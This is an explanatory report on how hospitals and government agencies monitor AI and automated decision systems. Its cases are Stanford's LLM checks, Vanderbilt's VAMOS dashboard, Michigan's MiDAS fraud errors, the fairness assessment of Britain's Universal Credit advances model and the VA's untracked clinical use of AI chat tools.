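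Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic update their language models and withdraw old ones on their own schedules, a problem hospitals don't have with models they train themselves. Stanford also reruns the test set whenever this happens and uses the results to decide whether to switch.

Between updates, Stanford relies on clinicians' verdicts. Keyes explained that a rising rate of disagreement might mean that doctors have started writing their notes differently or that the prompt needs work. The data science team then has to fix the problem, he said. This only works if the hospital collects the verdicts from the start. One of the seven automations, which finds patients who could move to a less intensive site, has no performance figure because Stanford launched it before consistently collecting feedback.

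The chat interface is harder to monitor because users can ask anything. Software sorts their questions into tasks, but the resulting chart is approximate. Two clinicians checked 100 questions and agreed with the software's medical categories 73.5% of the time on average. About 5% of users rate the answers, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive.

Stanford therefore also checks summaries automatically, using software that splits each one into claims and looks for support for each claim in the patient's record. A sample of 719 summaries from autumn 2025 had an average of 0.73 hallucinations (claims the record doesn't mention) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims the record contradicts) per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. The count doesn't measure how serious the errors are, since a wrong date counts as much as a wrong drug.

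According to Keyes, these checks led the team to recommend replacing an older model, GPT-4o mini, after the August 2025 report showed that it hallucinated far more than the two others in use.

An AI judge used to check another system can itself change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. A shift in those scores means the judge has changed. Because the fixed cases may no longer resemble current patients, clinicians should also review new cases.

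The checks require very different levels of access. Stanford's charts of response times, users and costs need only metadata about each session. To check a summary, a person or a program must read both the conversation and the patient's record.

### How Vanderbilt designed VAMOS

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has built a dashboard for all its AI models, called the Vigilant AI Monitoring and Operations System, or VAMOS. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*. They held nine sessions in which clinicians, leaders and technical experts helped create prototypes. Once they had a working version, they interviewed eight more people and revised the design. Specialists from several fields then looked for remaining usability problems.

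Peter Embí, who co-directs Vanderbilt's AI centre, listed the resulting requirements in a set of slides, *Creating an AI-Enabled, Academic Learning Health System* (2025). Technical staff need to detect drift, but the system also has to collect comments from the clinicians who use each algorithm, produce reports for several audiences and keep a log of notes and unfinished tasks. Anyone looking at a model should be able to find out what it does, how critical it is and whom to contact about it.

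VAMOS has three main views: a performance dashboard covering all the models, expandable "accordion" panels with a snapshot of each model, and a detailed page for each model. The first users were Vanderbilt's AI governance committee and its health IT department. A committee member can use the dashboard to decide which models to discuss, while the people responsible for a model are likely to spend more time on its page.

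In Embí's mock-up of the dashboard, each model has a status for performance, process, outcomes and fairness. If any status turns red, VAMOS alerts that model's contacts. A separate column shows notices, which can include user feedback, reviews due soon and planned upgrades. Upgrade notices could make problems much quicker to diagnose. When Mayo's prostate algorithm stopped receiving images, for example, such a notice would have given the team an obvious first thing to check.

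Routing alerts to named contacts is meant to fix unclear responsibility for AI. In *Beyond Deployment*, an interview with the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt, says that most healthcare organisations split this responsibility between departments and often nobody really owns it. A dashboard can then work perfectly while nobody acts on it. Vanderbilt's process includes finding the root cause of a problem, which may be a fault in the model or a person using it for the wrong patients.

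Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reported in 2026 that Vanderbilt had licensed the system for an open-source project whose participating health systems included the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham. The group was meeting regularly and working on common measures, but its members were still distributing a version of the software, which Embí called "clearly at a 1.0 version".

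Hospitals that share software must still each choose what to measure. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes one way to choose. A panel scored possible measures and kept those that received at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. Different groups then worked out where the data would come from and how to analyse it. The lower threshold for feasibility is sensible because the easiest measures to collect are often the least informative.

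### Reading overrides and acceptance rates

The override rate is the share of an AI system's proposals that people override, and the acceptance rate is the share they follow. Both are easy to collect if people respond with a click, but no single rate is right for every tool. Stanford's screen for surgical infections has a target agreement rate of only 10%, because it deliberately flags many patients to miss few infections. The same agreement rate for the hospice flags would be a serious problem for the data science team.

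A high override rate may mean that the tool is poor, even if it did well in testing. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. It passed on the usual measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who returns than to a random patient who doesn't. But most patients it flagged as high-risk did not return.

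This can easily happen when the event is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients will return. A model flags 40 of them, along with 190 (20%) of the other 950. It has caught 80% of the returns, but only 40 of its 230 flags, or 17%, are correct. Clinicians who see mostly false alarms will soon start to ignore every flag.

A better tool can have the same override rate if it sends duplicate alerts. If each of 100 patients triggers four alerts and the clinician accepts one per patient, the override rate is 75% per alert and zero per patient. The falls team calculated referral rates per visit but counted completed appointments per patient, partly because staff had cancelled some referrals as duplicates even though the patient had been seen.

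Overrides can also reflect sound judgement. A doctor is right to reject a falls referral for a hospice patient, and the hospital should fix the alert.

Low override rates are just as ambiguous. Clinicians who reject 2% of proposals may have an excellent tool, or they may be clicking "accept" to get through their work. An administrator needs more than the rate to tell which is true.

| Rate | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
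|---|---|---|
| High override | The tool is poor | Independent reviewers reject most of the same proposals |
| High override | Alerts are duplicates | The rate falls sharply when staff count patients instead of alerts |
| High override | Clinicians know something the tool doesn't | Rejections cluster in one type of patient, and the files bear out the reasons |
| Low override | The tool is accurate | Reviewers who haven't seen its answers reach the same ones |
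| Low override | People accept without thinking | They take seconds over hard cases and accept planted errors |

Independent review is the most useful of these, and a sample of 50 cases a quarter would be a start. Response times are easier to collect, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists them with override rates as indicators to monitor. Response times alone are weak evidence, because an experienced doctor may need only a few seconds for an easy case.

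Breaking the rate down by ward, shift and type of patient also helps. Gaube and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians and safety teams look for clusters of overrides every week or month, and after an incident or a software update. The cause may be a confusing screen, a lack of training or too much work. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) reviewed research on nurses' digital work and concluded that individual skill can't make up for poor design or inadequate staffing. Ranking nurses by how often they override an alert would therefore be a mistake, and would also teach them to click "accept".

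### Pausing, restricting, retraining or retiring a tool

Pausing makes sense when a tool may be harming patients and nobody knows why. The hospital needs to be able to work without it, which can be slow. When Mayo's artery algorithm failed, specialists took more than twice as long to do the work.

If the fault affects only some cases, staff can stop using the tool for those and keep it for the rest. Mayo stopped sending very large images to the artery algorithm, and the falls team excluded hospice patients. Rose imagines a model that predicts kidney function in very sick intensive-care patients. If doctors could also see its results for outpatients, whom it wasn't designed for, they might be falsely reassured and delay treatment. Limiting where the results appear might solve this without any change to the model.

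Retraining fits a model to newer data. Recalibration, a milder option, adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. Either can take weeks, so a hospital may have to pause or restrict the tool in the meantime.

Retraining can also make a model worse. Suppose an alert for blood clots works well, and doctors give the flagged patients drugs that prevent clots. The new records will include many high-risk patients who never had a clot, and a model trained on those records may learn that such patients are low-risk. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, cites a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining decisions.

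A hospital that rents a language model usually can't retrain it. It can change the prompt or the data the model receives, or switch to another model, as Stanford's team recommended for GPT-4o mini.

Retirement is right for a tool that keeps underperforming, or that works but isn't worth its cost. Mayo retired its prostate algorithm because it already had another suitable model. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing down the retirement criteria, the thresholds and the names of those responsible before launch. This is good advice, because by the time a tool disappoints, somebody's reputation will depend on it. Keyes and colleagues mention conflicting priorities and definitions of success as an obstacle to monitoring in large organisations.

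DiMe's playbook for hospitals recommends a fixed sequence: pause, recalibrate, retire. The sequence is easy to remember but too rigid for some cases. A scheduling tool with slightly inflated scores can keep running while staff recalibrate it, and a tool that nobody uses can be retired immediately.

### Evidence about patients

Most of what Stanford and Vanderbilt have published about monitoring concerns its design. The studies of VAMOS report what users wanted and how the team responded. These findings are useful to anyone building a similar system, but they don't cover patients' health.

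Stanford's reported results are mainly about use and money. Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat interface could save $2.2 million a year. They assume that 100 people each ask three questions a day and save 10 minutes per question. That comes to 50 hours a day, which they value at $120 an hour for every day of the year. They acknowledge that saved time often comes in fragments too short to use for anything else. They don't quantify the benefit to patients, but they describe a case in which ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital and helped doctors identify a cancer.

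*SmartAlert* (2025) describes a Stanford system that predicts when a repeat laboratory test for an inpatient is unnecessary. It concludes that the system can safely reduce such testing when a careful implementation and governance process supports it. Vanderbilt is running a randomised trial of an AI tool meant to prevent blood clots in hospital.

Even a clear success in either case would be evidence for the AI tool, or for the tool and its oversight together. Researchers would have to compare the same tool with and without monitoring to find out what the monitoring contributes. The VAMOS group could do this by introducing the dashboard at its member hospitals at different times, in random order.

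### Whether small hospitals can afford it

Unlike most hospitals, Stanford has data scientists in its IT department and academic researchers nearby. IHI says few health systems have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, and most rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. In a national sample of US hospitals, only 58.1% did any monitoring after launching AI in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review. Even Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and the lead author of the ChatEHR paper, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

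Computing often costs less than the staff time needed to check results. Stanford's chat interface costs about $1,500 a month in model fees. The accuracy test described in the Mayo section requires checking about 540 cases from after a change. If a physician spent 10 minutes on each at $120 an hour, that would cost $10,800, or about seven months of those fees. Stanford keeps this cost down by asking clinicians for a verdict as part of their normal work, and a small hospital could do the same.

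Small hospitals can also save money by monitoring tools according to risk. A tool that influences the treatment of very sick patients needs frequent review, while one that schedules appointments might need review twice a year. IHI's minimum is a fixed review schedule, a list of measures that staff must report, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep the tool.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the capabilities that tools share instead of every individual use. If ten tools write summaries, one set of checks could cover most of what can go wrong with them, and only the riskiest tools would need their own. This should be much cheaper, but the falls team would not have learned from a general check on summaries that it was referring hospice patients.

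Borrowed thresholds can raise false alarms when samples are small. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* (2026), which is aimed at smaller organisations, suggests an alert when accuracy differs by more than 10% between groups of patients. Suppose a hospital checks 50 cases from each of two groups, and the tool is really 85% accurate for both. A gap of more than 10 percentage points would still appear by chance about one time in eight. A small hospital would do better to combine several quarters of data before drawing conclusions.

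Hospitals that share a platform split the cost of the software and can warn each other about problems. Embí gives the example of a hospital with a larger Hispanic population than Vanderbilt's, which might notice a problem with a shared algorithm first and alert the others. So far this is mostly a plan. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) proposes another shared service and reports a feasibility study in simulation. Even with a shared platform, each hospital still needs somebody with the time to investigate a red status on a local ward.

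*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that nobody can monitor. Under these clauses, permission to use a system expires after a short period unless it passes a new evaluation. A hospital without a data scientist could get much the same protection by signing a one-year contract and paying an outside expert to test the tool on the hospital's own patients before renewing.

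## Benefit-fraud systems in Michigan and Britain: errors, appeals and differences between groups

People wrongly accused of benefit fraud have to appeal, and many never do, so an agency that judges its system by the appeals it loses can badly underestimate how often it wrongly accuses people. A hospital can track disagreement with an AI tool more easily, because doctors can reject a flag with a click and the hospital can count the rejections.

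### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in late 2013. It decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a report by the local television station FOX 17, puts the system's cost at $47 million and cites a state document describing it as designed to run without human intervention.

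Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, said that when MiDAS found a mismatch in someone's records, it sent them a questionnaire and entered a finding of fraud by default if they didn't answer in time. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), a February 2016 report from the state's Auditor General found that the system also approved and paid benefits, then later reversed its approvals. The agency then demanded the money back. FOX 17 also reported that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

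Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) puts the number of affected workers at about 40,000. If all their cases date from the 22 months between October 2013 and August 2015, that is about 1,800 a month. An administrator would want the monthly count from before the launch too, because a sudden jump in fraud findings needs an explanation even if nobody has appealed yet.

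Reviews of the findings produced very different error rates. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review made public in December 2016 found errors in 93% of the cases the computer had decided. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported that staff were reviewing about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far in 2017. These figures describe different batches of cases, so neither is the error rate for everything MiDAS did. If the lower rate held for all 28,000 cases, about 13,300 of the accusations would be wrong.

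The agency was in the best position to notice the problem because it held the fraud findings and the results of appeals from the start. A monthly chart of both would have given its director a reason to stop the system long before the auditor reported. Outsiders took longer to notice. Claimants sued in 2015, and FOX 17 ran a series of reports. That autumn, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The auditor's two reports followed in February and April 2016, more than two years after launch.

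The lawsuit took much longer. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants alleged that the agency had violated their right to due process and had collected money unlawfully. On orders from the state's Supreme Court, the Michigan Court of Appeals (2020) considered whether they had a valid constitutional claim. The case then returned to the Supreme Court, which ruled for the claimants by 4 votes to 3 in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The ruling lets people seek damages from the state for such constitutional violations if the law gives them no other remedy. Michigan settled the case for $20 million in October 2022, without a trial.

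MiDAS remained in use, and a later state audit found errors in the opposite direction. The news site Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and may have missed $840 million. In a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases, it had set the penalty wrongly or not at all in 84%. The auditors blamed faulty programming. People rarely appeal a penalty for being too low, so a count of appeals would not have revealed these errors.

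### What appeals leave out

Suppose an agency penalises 1,000 people for fraud, 80 of them appeal, and 68 win. Dividing 68 by 80 gives an error rate of 85%, while dividing it by 1,000 gives 6.8%. The true rate depends on how many of the 920 people who didn't appeal were innocent. If none were, the agency made 68 mistakes, or 6.8%, and if all were, it made 988, or 98.8%. The appeal results can't narrow this range, even if every appeal was decided correctly.

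The number of successful appeals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. The share of appeals that succeed may overstate or understate the error rate, because the people who appeal are not typical. Someone with clear proof of innocence has more reason to appeal than someone who is guilty, but an innocent person who never understood the letter won't appeal.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the best-known figure about MiDAS, a 92% error rate, and adds that fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals. The 92% looks like the share of appeals that the agency lost, which can differ from the share of all fraud findings that were wrong. The later review of computer-made decisions happened to give a similar number, but nobody could have known that from the appeals.

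According to Open Minds, the auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. An agency that sends confusing letters to old addresses would look more accurate than one that explains its accusations clearly, because fewer people would appeal successfully. Along with successful appeals, it would help to show how many letters came back undelivered and how many people never replied.

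### Reviewing a random sample

Independent reviewers can narrow the range by deciding a random sample of the 1,000 cases again. If they check 100 and find 60 wrong, the error rate for all 1,000 is probably between 50% and 70%. That range is about 20 percentage points wide, compared with 92 from the appeals alone. Precision depends mostly on how many cases they review, so a sample of 100 would be almost as precise for Michigan's 40,000 cases.

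In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already samples benefit claims and checks whether each payment was correct. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) says that 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26 was subject to sampling. The department estimates that it underpaid people by £1.2 billion that year through official mistakes. Many of them presumably didn't know they had been underpaid, so they could hardly have appealed.

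The findings from a random sample still depend on the reviewers' judgement. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, has objected since 2018-19 to how the department decides who is to blame for an error. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, the department sometimes records the error as theirs even though its own files contain the right figure. The department overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take income from other benefits into account. An agency that reviews its own decisions should let an outsider check some of the reviews.

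Reviewing penalised people also cannot reveal fraud the system missed. Suppose a tool flags 500 of 10,000 claims and staff confirm fraud in 300. If nobody checks the other 9,500, administrators can't tell whether the tool caught all the fraud or only a small part of it. Retraining it on confirmed cases won't fix this, because those are the kinds of fraud it can already find.

Staff also need to check some unflagged claims. If they check 500 of the 9,500 at random and find 5 frauds, the best estimate is that the tool missed 95 frauds and caught about three-quarters of the total, though the number missed could easily be anywhere from 30 to 220. The department picks some cases at random for a similar reason in its large review of existing Universal Credit claims, to check for new types of error.

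### The British model for advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024-25. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the model that has screened requests since May 2022. The model was trained on past cases and scores each request for the risk of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, the payment stops until a caseworker reviews the request, and the claimant has to provide more evidence.

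The caseworker makes the decision without seeing the score or knowing whether the model referred the request or it came from a control group. This design is much better than MiDAS's, because a caseworker who doesn't know the score can't defer to it.

The control group also lets the department test the model. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, says that caseworkers review a random sample of low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions" with high-risk ones. Fraud was 2.9 times as common among the requests the model flagged as in this combined sample. "Equal proportions" presumably means the same fraction of each group, because a sample that was half high-risk and half low-risk would have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk group, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

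A model with a ratio of 2.9 could still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25, which is at most 7.5% of the £0.8 billion. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, the rate among flagged requests would be 2.9 times that, or about 22%, and nearly four in five people whose payments the model stopped would be legitimate claimants. This calculation is rough because the 7.5% is a share of money, not of requests, and because other controls also stop some fraud. The department could resolve the question by publishing the actual percentage of flagged requests that are fraudulent, but it has published only ratios.

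The median delay for legitimate claimants was one day, but this doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. It also leaves out anyone who had a genuine claim but couldn't produce the evidence. The department counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses payment, so it would count such a person as a fraud that the model caught.

### What the fairness assessment found

The department compared groups by referral rate (the share of a group's requests that the model flags) and by the share of those referrals that are correct. For each measure, it divided the group's figure by that of a comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. It describes ratios below 0.80 or above 1.25 as "notable".

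| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
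| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem is with older claimants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags for the older group were correct only slightly more than half as often. The very large figure for people aged 66 and over deserves less weight because they made up only 0.1% of the data and qualify for Universal Credit in unusual circumstances only.

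The department regards a result as good if both ratios move in the same direction, so it was satisfied with the results for couples. This reading is strange, because a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. For example, if 40% of referrals of single people were correct, fewer than 10% of referrals of couples would be. The model flags couples slightly less often than single people, but on these figures it should probably flag them much less often.

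### Measures that disagree

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to judge because its fairness depends on the measure. The model flagged them more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its referrals were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. A third relevant measure is the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the model flags.

Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 requests, and 100 of group A's requests and 20 of group B's are fraudulent. Once the agency has chosen a threshold for group A, it can choose one for group B that makes the groups equal on any one of the measures.

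| Threshold | Referred | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 55 | 45 | 10% | 55% | 5.0% |
| Group B, equal referral rate | 100 | 16 | 84 | 10% | 16% | 8.6% |
| Group B, equal share correct | 20 | 11 | 9 | 2% | 55% | 0.9% |
| Group B, equal false-positive rate | 64 | 15 | 49 | 6.4% | 23% | 5.0% |

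If both groups are referred at the same rate, honest people in group B face checks much more often than honest people in group A. If referrals are equally accurate for both groups, honest people in group A face checks more than five times as often as those in group B. When fraud is more common in one group, a tool that flags any legitimate requests can't equalize referral rates, accuracy and how often honest people face checks. Somebody has to decide which of these matters most, preferably before seeing the results.

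When referrals are equally accurate for both groups, non-UK nationals are in much the same position as group A. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 45 of every 1,000 from non-UK nationals, and a fifth of the referrals in each group are correct. For every 1,000 requests from each group, the checks then fall on 16 legitimate UK claimants and 36 legitimate non-UK claimants. An official concerned with how caseworkers spend their time could call this even-handed, but a claimant with no money for food might reasonably disagree.

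The department didn't publish false-positive rates. It could estimate them because its control group includes requests that the model rated low-risk, although estimates for small groups would need a larger sample. The false-positive rate is the most relevant measure for people who did nothing wrong, and any dashboard for a fraud system should include it.

### How the results became public

The department had much of this information well before anyone outside did. According to an earlier audit report, described in UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the department was running a fairness analysis every week. In early 2024 it carried out a fuller one but didn't publish the results, arguing that this would make the model less effective against fraud. In its annual report, the department told Parliament only that there were no "immediate concerns" about discrimination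 or unfair treatment.

The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, called this "very disappointing" in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee asked the department to share the results, and its members received a private briefing in June. The assessment with the ratios above came out in July.

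That publication seems inconsistent with the earlier secrecy. If ratios by age and nationality would have helped fraudsters in 2024, they should also have helped them in 2025. Secrecy is easier to justify for the model's inputs and threshold, since a fraudster who knew them could adjust a false claim to avoid being flagged.

In December 2025, Schofield, the department's most senior official, sent the committee a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*. Schofield (2025) wrote that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then rejected, or at most about £700 per request. The department can't separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody can tell whether it pays for itself. Schofield also acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud on advances,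 which is why its estimate of the total is so vague.

Later that month, the department published an official transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*. According to the record, the department will retrain the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. But the department withheld the model's version, its architecture and how often staff use it. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 redacted fields. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can complain to a regulator if their freedom of information request is refused, but have no equivalent way to challenge redactions in these records.

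The department promised in July 2025 to retrain and retest the model. Trendall understood that details would appear in an "effectiveness assessment". The department wrote to the committee about that assessment in July 2026.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in Britain, visited the department and inspected classified information about the model. It closed its inquiry in August 2026, and its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the visit provided assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Confidential inspection is a reasonable way to check something that the department can't safely publish. But a model can still treat nationalities differently if it relies on other facts that tend to differ between them, and the department's own figure of 2.27 is a reason to keep checking for this.

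### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age. Of these, the 2025 assessment tested only age, which the department can calculate from the date of birth on every claim. It asks claimants about other characteristics in an optional questionnaire, but fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged gave usable answers, and the department won't analyse a characteristic below that level. It says its figures for couples and reported illness can't stand in for marital status and disability, because the legal definitions are different.

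The department is right to worry about missing answers, which cause the same problem as missing appeals. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, 600 of them answer a question about disability, and 90 say they are disabled. That is 15% of those who answered, but the true share of the 1,000 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the 400 who didn't answer are disabled, to 49%, if all of them are. Even with a 70% response rate, the range would be 30 percentage points wide.

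But as a result, nobody can check whether the model treats people differently by race or sex. Amnesty International, in evidence that Trendall quotes, said the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while using that limitation as an excuse. Deleting sensitive fields keeps the model from using race directly, but the agency then can't tell whether the model is using a substitute for it.

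There are serious arguments against collecting more data on claimants' characteristics. A database that links people's ethnicity, health and sexual orientation to a suspicion of fraud would do great harm if it leaked, or if a later government used it for something else. Claimants need the money, so they would have little choice but to answer a compulsory question. Some would suspect that their answers counted against them, and might lie or not apply. The agency could instead guess ethnicity from names and addresses, but it would often be wrong, and it would be guessing about people who had chosen not to say.

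The argument for testing seems stronger when a system can stop payments to people with little money, provided the agency keeps the data away from fraud investigators. A separate statistical team could store the answers under a code number, match them to the model's decisions and release only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. Caseworkers and the model's developers would never see anyone's answers. Instead of asking everyone, the agency could pick a few thousand claimants at random, explain the purpose and work hard to get replies, which would be more useful than an optional form that a large share of people skip.

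## The US Department of Veterans Affairs: AI use that could not be traced

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its clinicians use two general-purpose AI chat tools with patient information. When inspectors reviewed the tools in late 2025 and early 2026, the department couldn't measure how much clinical work staff did with them or identify the medical records written with their help. VA therefore had no count of clinical use to put on a dashboard, whereas Britain's benefits department could at least count the requests its model flagged.

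VA runs 171 medical centers and more than 1,000 outpatient clinics that serve about 9 million veterans a year, according to Military Times' *VA's top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named* (2026). Its clinicians can use two chat tools, the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information with a prompt (an instruction such as "draft a visit note") and can copy the answer into the patient's health record. VA had approved both tools, so the problem wasn't staff using unapproved AI.

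The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began reviewing the clinical use of generative AI chat tools in October 2025. In January 2026 it published an early warning, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the tools' risks. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. The inspectors interviewed leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. This is good evidence about how VA oversaw the tools, but not about how often the tools made mistakes or whether they harmed anyone.

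### What 135 shared prompts can show

The inspectors had no usage figures, so they looked for indirect signs of clinical use. Two staff members had built an app where colleagues could share prompts for the chat tools. It contained 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes.

These prompts prove that some staff had clinical uses in mind, but they don't show how common those uses were. If staff used each of the 79 clinical prompts once a week and each of the other 56 prompts 20 times, clinical work would make up about 7% of use, or about 97% if the frequencies were reversed. The people who share prompts may also differ from those who don't, and many users probably type their own instructions each time.

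The report also counts 10,997 active users over 90 days on a discussion site about VA GPT, some of whom may never have used the tool for a patient. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that VA has given more than 95,000 users access to VA GPT, but neither figure shows what people use the tool for.

### A search that found no mention of AI

The inspectors also searched the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, where staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year. The search found no mention of AI.

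This offers little reassurance, because staff had little chance of recognising and naming AI's part in an error. The form's list of causes had no AI category. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told VA OIG that a safety manager might file a report under what happened to the patient and never identify the chat tool's role. For example, if an AI-written summary omits an allergy and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the report may describe only a medication error, and the doctor may not know that AI wrote the summary.

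Suppose AI contributes to 500 errors or near misses in a year, staff report 100 of them, and each report has a 1% chance of mentioning AI. The chance that no report mentions AI is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A search of the reports could therefore well find nothing even if AI had contributed to hundreds of incidents.

Outside research gives some reason to expect errors. VA OIG cites a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-written clinical documentation, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The omission rate was 3.5%, and 17% of the omissions were similarly serious. Multiplying these figures gives rates of about 0.7% for serious hallucinations and 0.6% for serious omissions. The study didn't test VA's tools, so its rates may not apply there, but they make it hard to believe that VA's true figure is zero.

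Incident reports are still useful because one detailed report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to measure. But they are a poor way to estimate how often failures happen, because the number of reports depends on what staff notice and choose to write down. If VA adds an AI category and trains people to use it, reports that mention AI should rise even if the tools are no more dangerous. An administrator would also need to know how many notes the tools helped to write, because 50 incidents among 10,000 notes are more worrying than 50 among a million.

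### How the classification decided what VA monitored

VA applied stricter requirements to another AI tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. VA classed it as "high-impact", so it had testing before launch, continuing monitoring and a feedback route. The 56 shared prompts for clinical notes served a similar purpose, but VA didn't class the chat tools as high-impact, so none of those requirements applied.

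The term "high-impact" comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the director of the White House budget office to federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, their access to services, or their health and safety. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses. The right-hand column shows what each could mean for a chat tool that drafts notes.

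| Minimum practice | Possible application to a chat tool |
|---|---|
| Test before deployment | Run common prompts on past visits and count errors and omissions |
| Assess the impact | Write down the purpose, benefits and risks, have someone independent review them, and get a signature from whoever accepts the risk |
| Monitor performance and harm | Check a sample of notes every month |
| Train users | Teach clinicians which errors to look for |
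| Provide human oversight | Require a clinician to approve each note |
| Offer remedies or appeals | Let patients ask a person to correct their record |
| Collect feedback | Add a button for reporting a bad draft |

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices for high-impact uses, and must safely stop any use that doesn't comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, but must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the budget office. Small, short pilots can be exempt. VA still applied the safeguards to the scribe during its pilot, but not to a chat tool with far more users.

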